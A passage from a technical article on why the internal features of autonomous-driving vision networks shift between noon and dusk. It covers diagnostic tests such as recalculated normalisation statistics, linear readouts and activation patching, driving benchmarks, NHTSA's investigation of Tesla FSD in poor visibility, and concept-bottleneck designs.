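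For real night images the evidence conflicts. Lengyel and colleagues trained a classifier on daytime photographs of ten kinds of everyday object. It was right on 80.4 per cent of new daytime photographs and 48.3 per cent of night ones. They report that recalculating the statistics for each test batch significantly improved accuracy at night. On the same dataset, however, Luo, Wang and colleagues (*Similarity Min-Max*, 2023) found that this raised accuracy only from 53.32 to 54.25 per cent. The stored statistics therefore explained little of the night-time loss in their network. The day and night photographs in this dataset also show different objects, so light may not account for the whole gap.

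To test a driving network, the engineer recalculates the statistics from dusk images, without labels, and scores the units again. In Schneider and colleagues' experiment, about 8 images were enough to improve on the stored values, and 16 to 32 gave most of the benefit. The images should come from many streets, because 32 frames from one junction would adapt the network to that junction as well as to dusk. Klingner, Ayache and Fingscheidt (2022) use updated statistics as a remedy in *Continual BatchNorm Adaptation (CBNA) for Semantic Segmentation*, but this test uses them only to find the cause.

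### Few night images in the training data

Most large driving datasets consist mainly of daytime images. Tu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *DriveDiTFit*, compare five of them:

| Dataset | Day | Night | Dawn or dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | – | – |
| nuScenes | 88.4% | 11.6% | – |
| Waymo | 81.0% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Zenseact | 77.3% | 19.0% | 3.6% |
| BDD100K | 52.6% | 40.4% | 7.2% |

*Multi-Modal Guided Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2026) counts 36,728 daytime, 27,961 nighttime and 5,027 dawn or dusk training images in BDD100K, which gives nearly the same shares.

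Training minimises the average error, so rare conditions have little influence on it. If night makes up 10 per cent of the images, halving the night error from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the average by 0.02. Lowering the daytime error by 0.03 lowers the average by 0.027. If the same units can make only one of these improvements, training will favour the daytime one.

The stored statistics also depend on the share of night images. If a feature's mean is 10 by day and 1 at night, its stored mean is 9.1 with 10 per cent night images and 6.4 with 40 per cent. The second value is closer to the night mean, but it fits neither condition well. Adding night images therefore doesn't remove the normalisation problem by itself.

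Tu and colleagues say that the predominance of clear daylight in training data often lowers performance at night. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for changed conditions, provides some counter-evidence. A network trained on BDD100K to list the kinds of object in each image scored slightly higher on images taken outside daytime than on a mixture. Roughly half of its training images were not from daytime. Earlier studies had found worse detection and segmentation outside daytime, and both tasks need more precise features than listing objects does. The result also describes the network's outputs rather than its units.

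To test whether a scarcity of dusk images in training makes the features move, the engineer trains the same network several times on simulated scenes, with dusk images making up 0, 10 and 40 per cent of the training set. The scenes and the total number of images stay the same. If the stability scores improve as the share of dusk images rises, scarcity contributes to the movement. Each network should use normalisation statistics freshly calculated for each light, because otherwise the effect of a better stored mean could be mistaken for the effect of better learned filters.

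### A training objective that rewards storing brightness

An autoencoder stores brightness because it must reconstruct the image, and nothing in a network like Plebe and Da Lio's Net2 prevents the car units from storing it. If this explanation is right, training on more night images would not necessarily make the car units more stable, because the decoder would still need the brightness of every frame.

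The closest evidence comes from contrastive training without an autoencoder. Zhu and colleagues trained an ordinary contrastive network, and the light became much harder to identify in its last block. When they trained a network of the same design to also group images by their light, the accuracy of identifying the light fell only slightly in that block. The training objective therefore affected how much lighting information remained readable in the late layers, but the experiment doesn't show how far single units moved.

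For an autoencoder, the engineer can train a second version whose image decoder receives the frame's average brightness and colour as separate inputs, so the encoder has less need to store them. If the car units are consistently steadier across several training runs, the reconstruction objective was part of the cause. If they aren't, the objective may still be responsible, since the decoder also needs information about where the shadows fall.

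### Colour, texture and surroundings

A network can rely on cues that change with the light, such as texture and colour. A low sun exaggerates the grain of asphalt, and a sodium lamp removes most differences of colour. A network may also learn a shortcut, a rule that works on the training images but not in general. For example, it might recognise cars partly by the shadow beneath them, which street lamps can shift or remove.

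Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, drew wide attention to image classifiers' reliance on texture. They generated images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. A standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9 per cent for that image, whereas people usually classified such images by shape. The same architecture learned to rely on shape when trained on images with altered textures.

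A later paper, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), argues that the borrowed textures still contained colours and pieces of outline, and filled the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. They shuffled large patches to disrupt global shape and small patches to disrupt local shape, smoothed surfaces to reduce texture, and removed colour.

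| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| CLIP ViT, trained with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

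Every network in the table depended most on local shape, though better training reduced that dependence. The texture result is less conclusive because the smoothing filter left about half of the measured texture in place. The ranking also changed with the subject. Networks for satellite images depended more on texture, and networks for medical images depended more on colour. Burgert and colleagues did not test driving networks, so an engineer can't assume that either account applies to lane units.

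The same method works on lighting pairs. The engineer converts both images to greyscale and recalculates the stability score using the original variance. If the score falls from 0.6 to 0.2, much of the movement came from colour. This conclusion holds only if the unit still responds to an added car in the grey images. The engineer can test texture in the same way by smoothing both images, and test the surroundings by replacing the sky in both.

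### Noise, clipping and glare

A sensor counts the photons that reach each pixel, and a count of N typically varies by about √N. Suppose a lane marking sends 8,000 photons to its pixel and the asphalt beside it sends 2,000. The difference is 6,000, and its uncertainty is the square root of the total count, √10,000, or 100. In a hundredth of the light, the difference is 60 and the uncertainty is 10, so the edge is still clear. In a ten-thousandth of the light, the average difference is 0.6 and the uncertainty is 1, so the edge can't be reliably detected. Raising the camera's gain doesn't help, because it multiplies the difference and the uncertainty equally.

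Averaging over neighbouring pixels reduces noise but blurs narrow markings. Lengyel and colleagues describe this trade-off in their edge filters, where a small filter keeps detail but is sensitive to noise, while a large one is more robust but may miss important details. Noise should therefore hide a distant car, which covers few pixels, before a near one.

The bright parts of a night image can lose information too. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) describes BDD100K's night images as much darker than its day images, with harsh bright lights and low dynamic range. Clipping can erase an edge close to a headlamp, and glare can reduce the edge's contrast until noise hides it.

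To isolate these effects, the engineer applies each one separately to the noon image at its original brightness. The added noise should give the image the same noise-to-signal ratio as the dusk image. To reproduce clipping, the engineer caps the pixel values so that the same area saturates as in the dusk image. Adding a veil of light reproduces glare. A large movement shows that the unit is sensitive to the damage, but determining whether the information about the car is gone requires the readout test described below.

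### Light that adds content

*Nighttime Autonomous Driving Scene Reconstruction with Physically-Based Gaussian Splatting* (2026) defines night driving scenes as combining little light from the sky with sharp local sources such as headlights, buildings and street lamps. These local sources add shapes absent at noon: cones of light on the road, several shadows for one pedestrian, and reflections that resemble lamps. Luo and colleagues likewise say that night changes the meaning of an image as well as its brightness.

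Some of a feature's response to lighting may be correct. The glow of headlights on a bend can show that a car is coming before the car is visible, so a good car unit may reasonably react to it. Lighting can also hide content. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) rendered a truck with one indicator lit. They included night scenes but avoided sunset, because the lamp could become very hard to see.

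A simulator can separate the effects of different light sources. Light adds linearly before the camera applies gamma and clipping, so an image of a street lit by the sky and lamps is the sum of one lit by the sky alone and one lit by the lamps alone. The engineer can render the scene once under each source, add the images in any combination, apply the camera's processing and see which source changes the unit's output.

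In recorded drives, the traffic also changes with the time of day. Frames in *DrivIng* (2026), a driving dataset, contain on average 20.6 labelled objects by day, 15.0 at dusk and 12.8 at night. A unit that counted cars perfectly would therefore have a lower average at night, which could be mistaken for an effect of the lighting. Recalculating the normalisation statistics on the night frames would correct for the reduced traffic as well as the darkness. Lighting pairs avoid both errors because the traffic is the same in both frames.

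### The order of the tests

It makes sense to start with the tests that need no retraining:

1. Score every layer on the same lighting pairs. A high score in the first layer means that the movement starts with the pixels. A sudden rise further on points to the step between two layers. Schneider and colleagues found the largest shifts in early and late layers that shrink the feature grid, so it isn't enough to test only the last layer.
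2. Apply gain alone to the noon images, before rounding to 256 brightness levels. If this moves a unit almost as far as dusk does, brightness probably accounts for most of the movement.
3. Apply noise alone at the original brightness.
4. Recalculate the normalisation statistics from the dusk images and repeat the comparison between noon and dusk.
5. Refit a linear readout on the dusk features.

Linear readouts can test whether features still encode a concept, such as cars, after the light changes. A linear readout is a linear classifier of the kind used to find concept directions. The engineer trains one on noon features and tests it on dusk features, then trains a second on dusk features without changing the encoder. If the first fails at dusk and the second succeeds, the dusk features still contain the information in a different form, for example shifted by a common offset.

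A failure of the second readout is harder to interpret. Theodoridis and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each layer of six small vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They first averaged each layer's values over the whole image to find out which of the truck's indicators was lit, and the classifiers did little better than chance in the vision encoder. When they averaged the left and right parts of the image separately, accuracy at 5 metres reached about 85 per cent in one model and 73 per cent in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0. The encoder had kept the lamp's position, but averaging over the whole image had discarded it.

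In the language part of the models, accuracy then rose from roughly 10 to 90 per cent within one or two middle layers. Later layers receive information about the image only through earlier ones, so the information must already have been there in a form the earlier readouts couldn't use. A failed linear readout should therefore be followed by a stronger one, such as a small neural network that keeps the positions of the features. If the stronger readout succeeds, the information is present but not linearly readable. If it also fails, the information may be lost, or the readout may still be too weak or have too few training images.

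Testing the same readouts on earlier layers helps locate where information is lost. If they succeed on layer 3 but fail on layer 4, the loss probably occurs between the two. If a separate network trained directly on the dusk images also fails, the camera may not have recorded enough information.

A successful refit can mislead if the new readout detects cars by their lit headlights, which the noon images lack, so the test cars should have their headlights off. Near and distant cars should be tested separately, because Theodoridis and colleagues found the presence of a pedestrian easier to read from the features at 5 to 20 metres than at 30 to 50. They also found cases in which a linear readout succeeded but the model gave the wrong answer, so a model may not use the information in its features.

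The engineer can confirm simulator results on real streets with *DarkDriving* (2026), which provides precisely aligned real images of driving scenes by day and night. According to the paper, no earlier dataset offered such images.

### A worked case with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A driving network has 16 car units, and their average stability score between noon and dusk is 0.80. The engineer has 1,200 frozen simulator scenes, each rendered at noon and at dusk, both with and without an added parked car whose lamps are off. The added car is 15 metres away in half the scenes and 60 metres away in the other half.

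The layer scores are 0.70, 0.66, 0.71 and 0.76, so the movement begins in the first layer. The engineer then tests the car units, using the same variance throughout so that the rows are comparable:

| Comparison | Average score of car units |
|---|---|
| Noon and dusk | 0.80 |
| Noon and noon with lower gain | 0.42 |
| Noon and noon with dusk noise | 0.10 |
| Noon and dusk, statistics recalculated | 0.34 |
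| Noon and dusk without lamps, statistics recalculated | 0.15 |

Lower gain alone produces about half of the movement, and recalculating the statistics removes more than half, so stored statistics are a major cause. Switching off the street lamps and headlights lowers the score by a further 0.19, so their light also contributes. The effects may not add up exactly, because a unit's responses to brightness and to lamps can reinforce or cancel each other.

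The engineer trains the readouts on two thirds of the scenes and tests them on the other third. Guessing would be right half the time, and with 400 test images at each distance, the standard error of the accuracy is at most 2.5 percentage points.

| How the engineer detects the car | Correct at 15 m | Correct at 60 m |
|---|---|---|
| Noon readout, noon images | 97% | 88% |
| Noon readout, dusk images | 64% | 52% |
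| Noon readout, dusk images, statistics recalculated | 88% | 55% |
| Linear readout refitted at dusk | 94% | 57% |
| Stronger readout refitted at dusk | 95% | 58% |
| Separate network trained on dusk images | 96% | 59% |
| Linear readout refitted on noon images with dusk noise | 95% | 60% |

At 15 metres, the dusk features still contain almost all the information about the car. The noon readout fails because the features now encode that information differently, and recalculating the statistics corrects most of the problem. At 60 metres, none of the methods does much better than guessing at dusk, including the network trained directly on dusk images. Noise alone causes nearly the same failure in noon images, so the sensor probably lost the information about the distant car before the image reached the encoder.

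The average score did not show this difference. Noise moved the car units by only 0.10 on average, yet it accounted for nearly all the lost detections at 60 metres. A car that far away changes the units only slightly even at noon, so a small disturbance is enough to hide it.

The remaining score of 0.15 could come from scarce dusk images, the reconstruction objective or cues such as colour. Colour is the easiest of these to test, by converting the images to greyscale. If the score stays at 0.15, the engineer can smooth the textures and replace the sky before starting new training runs.

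## Checking whether unstable features harm detection and driving

A unit can change a lot at dusk without doing any harm. Net2's car units changed visibly with the light, yet its car score fell by only 0.0054 between sunshine and darkness. Once an engineer knows why the features change, it is worth checking whether the change harms detection or driving before trying to fix it.

### How movement reaches the output

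For a linear readout with weights w, a change Δz in the latent vector changes the output by w · Δz, so only movement along w affects it. The toy network that reported a car when a − b was above 1 has w = (1, −1). When both units fell by 2, its vector moved by 2.8 but the output stayed the same. If a alone fell by 1.5, the vector would move about half as far, but the output would fall by 1.5. In a decoder with several layers, the formula holds approximately for small changes if w is replaced by the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each unit.

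*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the extreme case, a direction that has no effect on any later component. Features can move any distance along such a direction without changing the output.

Later stages can also keep feature changes from affecting the output in other ways. Many networks set negative values to 0, so a unit whose value falls from −1 to −3 before that step passes on 0 both times. A second unit may carry the same information, and a tracker that follows vehicles over time can fill in a few missed detections. Driving also corrects some errors. If the car steers slightly too far left in one frame, the next image shows the mistake and the network can correct it. This works best when the errors vary from frame to frame, but dusk lasts for many minutes and may push every frame's error in the same direction.

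A mismatch between a driving policy and the features it receives can severely harm driving, even without a change in lighting. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a perception network twice on the same simulated camera and lidar data, starting from different random weights. The two versions mapped the road almost equally well, with a mean IoU of 0.593 and 0.586. A policy trained on the first version's features had a driving score of 98.58 out of 100 with those features, but only 34.91 with the second version's.

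Li and colleagues then fitted a linear map from the second version's features to the first's, using 2,048 pairs of latent vectors. With this map, the unchanged policy scored 96.00. The second version had kept nearly all the information the policy needed, but in a form the policy could not use. Centred kernel alignment would have been a poor way to detect this mismatch. Li and colleagues found high similarity scores in the later layers of networks trained with the same labels, and they caution that such similarity does not make two networks interchangeable.

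The fall to 34.91 does not estimate the harm from a lighting change, because a new random start can rearrange every unit and dusk cannot. The driving test also covered only one situation, a right turn followed by a merge into dense traffic. The same repair would still make a good lighting test. An engineer would fit a linear map from dusk features to noon features, place it in front of the fixed policy, and drive through new scenes at dusk. If the driving score recovers, a simple correction can undo the change in the features.

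### Putting the noon features back

Activation patching tests the link between features and output more directly. It copies internal values from one run of a network into another:

1. Run the network on a noon image and save the values of its units.
2. Run it on the matching dusk image and record the output.
3. Run the dusk image again, but overwrite some chosen units with their noon values before the later layers read them.
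4. Check how far the output returns to its noon value.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends dividing the recovery by the gap between the two original runs. For a lighting pair, this gives

ρ = (M with noon values − M at dusk) / (M at noon − M at dusk)

where M is any score for the output. Suppose a planner that reads all 128 units stays in its lane in 90 per cent of noon scenes and 70 per cent of dusk scenes. If restoring the 16 car units raises the dusk figure to 85 per cent, ρ is 0.75. If restoring 16 random generic units raises it only to 72 per cent, ρ is 0.10, and the car units clearly matter more. A value above 1 means that the patch overshot the noon result, and a negative value means that it made the dusk result worse. The ratio needs a sizeable gap. Net2's loss of 0.0054 on cars would be too small a denominator.

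In a network built like Net2, the car decoder reads only the 16 car units, so replacing all 16 always reproduces the noon car map and gives ρ = 1. The engineer has to replace only some of those units at a time, or use a planner that also reads the generic units.

Even an informative recovery doesn't prove that a repair is possible, because the noon values may contain details that the dusk image never recorded. To help check this, the engineer can run a second patch that corrects each dusk value for that unit's average shift, measured on other scenes, instead of inserting the noon values. If the output recovers almost as well, recalibration may be enough. If only the true noon values help, either the loss depends on the scene or the camera didn't capture the needed detail at dusk.

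The engineer should also patch in the other direction, inserting dusk values into the noon run. Suppose a planner brakes if either of two units signals a car, and both do at noon but neither does at dusk. Restoring one unit's noon value at dusk brings the braking back, while inserting one unit's dusk value at noon changes nothing. If the planner instead needs both signals, restoring one noon value is not enough to bring the braking back, but inserting one dusk value stops it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, links the two directions to whether a component is sufficient or necessary for a behaviour.

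A failed patch is weaker evidence than a successful one. Combining noon values in 16 units with dusk values in the other 112 may give the later layers a combination that never occurred in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* also notes that several circuits may do the same job, or that the behaviour may depend on many units together.

Patching along a direction instead of replacing whole units can also mislead. Suppose unit a is 2 at noon and 0 at dusk but doesn't affect the output, while unit b affects the output but is 0 in both lights. If the engineer copies the noon value along the direction halfway between the two units, the dusk vector moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The output changes because b is now 1, a value that neither image produced. The direction then looks responsible for the damage at dusk, although neither unit caused it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* calls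 such a result an illusion.

No published driving study appears to have replaced night features with day features, but researchers have used this kind of replacement, called patching, on other image networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) patched a network that counts objects. The network output "2" for an image with two objects and "1" for a matching image with one. The experiment copied the values at the second object's position from the two-object run into the one-object run, layer by layer, and measured how far the output shifted towards "2". *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) patched networks that answer questions about images, using image pairs such as a puppy and a goat, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

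*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studies networks that are closer to driving because they turn images and instructions into physical actions. It measures error in the action itself and notes that patching takes a lot of compute, since every layer and position needs another run. This is manageable for a small driving encoder. Patching 128 units one at a time in 1,000 scenes takes 128,000 runs, or about 36 minutes at 17 milliseconds each. A full simulated drive takes more compute because the simulator must render every moment under both lighting conditions.

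### Comparing movement and error scene by scene

Correlation takes less work than patching and can be used with any set of lighting pairs. For each pair, the engineer measures how far the features moved and how much the output worsened, for example by the drop in car IoU, and then checks whether the scenes whose features moved most also lost the most accuracy. A rank correlation uses only the order of the scenes, so a few total failures don't dominate the result.

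The total distance the features move is a poor measure, since much of that movement may be in directions that don't affect the decoder's output. Movement along the gradient should predict the error better. If neither predicts it, the errors may come from small changes in a few units, as in the earlier worked case where noise hid a distant car.

A strong correlation between feature movement and detection error can also mislead. Suppose the features move by 0.2 on lit streets and 0.8 on unlit ones, while car IoU falls by 0.02 and 0.20. Across all streets, movement and error increase together, but the camera also loses more detail on unlit streets, which could cause the errors by itself. The engineer should therefore calculate the correlation separately for lit and unlit streets, and for near and distant cars. Patching the scenes where features move most can then show whether the movement causes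 the errors.

### From corrupted photographs to corrupted drives

Most research on corrupted images tests only a network's output, not its features. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and altered brightness, to standard photographs at five strengths. Michaelis and colleagues applied the same kinds of corruption to object detection that year, partly on street scenes, and saw accuracy fall to as little as 30 to 60 per cent of its normal level. In 2023, RoboBEV extended such tests to networks that combine images from several cameras into a view from above, using eight kinds of corruption that included bright and dark images.

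Recent benchmarks also test the planned path. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) adjusts a driving network during use, without labels. Under altered brightness, the adjustment reversed on average 24.7 per cent of the increase in path error and 32.2 per cent of the increase in collisions. In the heaviest fog, it reversed 57.6 per cent of the increase in path error but only 23.3 per cent of the increase in collisions, so a large improvement in path error can bring only a modest improvement in safety.

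A planner can also become more robust without steadier camera features, so better driving in bad conditions is not evidence that the features are steadier. *PriorEye* (2026) lets the planner retrieve visual information about the location from a memory that a dirty or dazzled camera cannot damage. Under severe simulated mud, the ordinary planner lost 53.2 per cent of its score, while the planner with the memory lost 32.5 per cent.

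### What open-loop scores miss

An open-loop test gives a planner recorded images and compares its planned path with the human driver's. The planner never controls the car, so its mistakes don't affect the next image. These tests can make darkness look almost harmless. For one driving model in *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), the average path error over three seconds was 0.39 metres on clean images and 0.40 metres on moderately darkened ones. The collision rate was 0.14 per cent in both cases.

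The model may cope well with moderate darkness, but this test would miss many problems. A planner given the car's speed can often predict the next three seconds fairly well by assuming the car continues straight, even with little visual information.

The average error also does not show which direction the errors are in. A planner that drifts to the right by 0.2 metres every second has errors of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres after one, two and three seconds. Their average is 0.4 metres, the same as the model's result on the darkened images. If this planner actually drove a car 1.8 metres wide, starting in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane, the car would cross the line after just over four seconds. A planner with the same average error but errors to both sides could stay in the lane.

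A closed-loop test lets the planner drive in a simulator, where each action affects the next image. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) uses a suitable design, which keeps the sensor damage in place along a whole CARLA route, excludes the test routes from training and averages three full runs. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that falls with each infraction, so a planner can't get a high score by standing still. To test lighting, the engineer would run the planner on the same routes with the same traffic settings at noon and at dusk.

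### Time of day as one factor among five

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested driving policies in closed loop in VISTA, a simulator that builds photorealistic scenes from recorded drives. They described each environment by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day, and the kind of road users present. They trained most of the policies on dry, rural summer days with cars present, then tested them with one, two or three factors changed.

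Each test consisted of 100 drives, each lasting 200 steps, or 6.7 seconds. A drive succeeded if the policy reached the end without an early stop. On average, changing from rural to urban scenes lowered success by 31.15 per cent, and changing from day to night lowered it by 31.00 per cent. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by 10.27 per cent, and rain by 6.86 per cent.

Mallak and Maalouf say the urban and night changes caused the largest single-factor drops in success, but their results include larger ones. Going from night to day lowered success by 67.4 per cent, and going from autumn to spring lowered it by 84.63 per cent. The ranking therefore depends on the direction of the change and on which policies are averaged. Time of day is clearly among the most damaging factors, but its exact rank is uncertain.

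The choice of features made a large difference. Some policies learned from driving images alone. Others used features from DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2, networks that were pretrained on large image collections and were not trained further. A small vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a set of patches, then chose the action.

| Policy | No change | One factor | Two factors | Three factors |
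|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 features with ViT | 100% | 88.96% | 87.55% | 89.82% |
| CLIP features with ViT | – | 86.89% | 84.77% | 89.18% |
| DINO features with ViT | – | 86.20% | 81.86% | 85.33% |
| ViT without pretrained features | 100% | 63.28% | 56.28% | 49.43% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 40.88% | 40.66% | 39.20% |
| ViT with 16 frames | 61.0% | 60.51% | 46.32% | 36.91% |

For BLIP-2, the choice of environments can explain the slight rise from two to three changes. The policy's weakest results were 60.6 and 63.6 per cent, on dry urban days with cars and with animals. These count towards the averages for one and two changes, but the three-change average includes no such environment. Without the urban test, the one-change average would be about 96 per cent.

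When the only change was from day to night, the BLIP-2 policy still succeeded in 92.1 per cent of drives, a loss of 7.9 points. In urban scenes, it did better at night (84.8 per cent) than by day (60.6 per cent). Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may restore useful edges, but the night recordings could also have come from easier streets. Their tests excluded scenes used in training, and their night drives did not exactly repeat the day drives. The drop of 31 per cent may therefore reflect differences in the road as well as the light.

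The 16-frame policy averaged 49.2 per cent success across all changed environments, compared with 57.2 per cent for the same kind of policy with one frame. Simply adding earlier frames did not make driving more robust here. This result is relevant to Net3, which also used earlier frames, but to shape its features during training.

BLIP-2 needed about 2.4 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels some 33 metres, so this policy could not drive in real time. DINO took roughly 40 milliseconds and would be far more practical. Mallak and Maalouf did not measure how much any of the features changed at night. Their results show that policies that use pretrained features drive better in changed conditions, but more stable features are only one possible reason.

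### The same streets in ten styles

*The Constant Eye* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of appearance. Its benchmark, navdream, starts with 2,304 real driving scenes from NAVSIM, a collection for testing planners. An image generator redrew each scene in ten styles while changing the layout as little as possible. Three of the styles change the lighting, to sunrise, sunset and dappled light, but none shows night. The others include rain, snow, dust, blur and an imitation of CARLA's graphics.

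The study tested three planners. LTF calculates a path directly, DiffusionDrive refines rough paths by removing noise, and GTRS-Dense picks the best path from a large set of candidates. For each planner, the study compared the original version, a version trained on five of the new styles, and a version with frozen features from DINOv3, a large pretrained image network. The final test used the other five styles. The score is a weighted average of measures such as progress and comfort, multiplied by penalties for serious faults such as collisions and leaving the road.

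| Planner | Version | Original images | New styles | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | Original | 84.5 | 76.0 | 10.1% |
| LTF | Trained on other styles | 85.2 | 81.9 | 3.8% |
| LTF | Frozen DINOv3 | 85.7 | 84.8 | 1.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | Original | 87.3 | 80.4 | 7.9% |
| DiffusionDrive | Trained on other styles | 86.6 | 82.0 | 5.3% |
| DiffusionDrive | Frozen DINOv3 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 0.7% |
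| GTRS-Dense | Original | 87.9 | 82.9 | 5.8% |
| GTRS-Dense | Trained on other styles | 87.9 | 85.2 | 3.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | Frozen DINOv3 | 87.8 | 87.2 | 0.7% |

The planners failed in different ways, which an average of their scores would hide. LTF left the drivable area more often, which lowered its score for staying on it from 92.4 to 87.5. GTRS-Dense lost only 1.7 points on that measure, but its progress score fell from 81.8 to 75.9, and in one example it planned almost no movement.

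As a remedy, Wang and colleagues keep DINOv3's weights fixed and train only a small adapter and the planner that follows it. The most informative comparison used a smaller DINOv3 network in LTF, either frozen or trained further for driving. Both versions scored 86.4 on the original images, but in the new styles the frozen version scored 84.5 and the other 79.9. Since both started from the same pretrained network, the further training probably made the planner more dependent on appearance.

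The direct comparison of features is only visual. For one scene, DINOv3's features for the same position stayed close together across styles, while those of GTRS-Dense's original encoder scattered widely. This is consistent with the driving scores, but it doesn't test scene by scene whether less stable features go with worse driving. Calculating stability scores for the frozen and retrained versions of DINOv3 over all 2,304 scenes would show whether the version that lost more points also had less stable features.

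The main results pool the five test styles, so they don't give the loss for sunset alone. An image generator can also change a small car or a worn marking. NAVSIM rates a planned path without producing new images as the car follows it, so the scores leave out part of what closed-loop driving would test.

### Evidence from the road

Crash records can show whether poor light is dangerous in practice, but not whether unstable features are the cause. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 accidents of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 accidents of human-driven vehicles. Vehicles with automated driving were generally less likely to have an accident than human-driven vehicles in similar situations, but they were 5.25 times as likely to have one at dawn or dusk.

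That figure does not isolate the effect of light on cameras, because many automated vehicles also use lidar and radar, which do not depend on daylight. The estimate is also uncertain because it is based on accident reports rather than kilometres driven in each lighting condition, and few accidents happen in the short periods around sunrise and sunset.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-supervised system that relies only on cameras. The investigation concerns glare and airborne obstructions such as dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not recognise the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records include further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them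 FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). Tesla told the agency that a newer version of its system for detecting poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. A crash rate can't be calculated from the nine crashes without a count of the kilometres driven in glare.

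NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026) defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. A footnote lists darkness as a condition that headlights may clear, so the investigation has little to do with ordinary darkness. NHTSA asked Tesla how far away FSD can detect objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. It also asked why a 2024 update changed a warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion since.

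Steadier car units alone would not solve the problem NHTSA describes, because the system must also detect when visibility is too poor for the camera. *DRIVE-C* (2026) tests this ability on driving images with 12 kinds of damage. Its baseline network predicts a score that should fall as the damage gets worse. The correlation with the true severity was 0.77 for underexposed images, between 0.47 and 0.64 for glare and low light, and −0.16 for sensor noise. A network can therefore detect a dark image fairly reliably but miss noise that hides a distant car.

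## Building a latent space that separates lighting from scene content

When tests show that moving features harm driving, an engineer can change how the network stores the scene. The aim is a latent vector in which some units carry the cars and lanes and stay put when the light changes, while other units carry the light. The available designs enforce different parts of this aim:

| Design | What it enforces | What can still go wrong |
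|---|---|---|
| Reserved concept units | The units contain the concept | They may contain the light too |
| Concept bottleneck | The decision uses only the concept values | Those values may vary with the light |
| Concept whitening | The units do not correlate, and chosen axes point towards concepts | An axis may point partly towards daylight |
| Content and appearance parts, trained on lighting pairs | The content part agrees between two lights | Objects that darkness hides may drop out of it |
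| Colour-invariant input filter | The network receives edges with little colour or brightness | Noise and missing detail remain |
| Explicit lighting part | Some units carry the light | The other units may carry it as well |

Recent driving research commonly divides latent spaces by meaning, but the divisions are often unrelated to lighting. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) surveys models that predict how a street scene will develop, some of which keep static and moving features in separate memories. Dusk changes the appearance of both parked and moving cars, so this division doesn't isolate lighting.

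### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Koh and colleagues proposed concept bottleneck models in 2020. The encoder computes a value for each named concept, such as a wheel or a window, and a small second stage calculates the result from those values alone. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, write the score of a class y as

s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

where z₁ is the value of the first concept and w₁ is its weight for that class. If "wheel" has a weight of 2 for cars and "window" a weight of 1, then values of 0.9 and 0.6 give a car score of 2.4, and an engineer can see how much each concept contributed. The design guarantees that the decision depends on the image only through the concept values. It doesn't guarantee that the concept values depend only on the concepts.

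Labels leave this gap because they are yes or no, while the concept values are graded. Suppose the wheel unit gives 0.95 for a wheel at noon and 0.80 for the same wheel at dusk. Both count as a correct "yes". The usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the value, is 0.05 at noon and 0.22 at dusk, so training pushes the dusk value upwards. But keeping the difference may lower another term in the loss by more than it raises this one, and a later stage can use the difference to distinguish noon from dusk. Researchers call this concept leakage, meaning that a value trained to represent one concept also carries information about something else.

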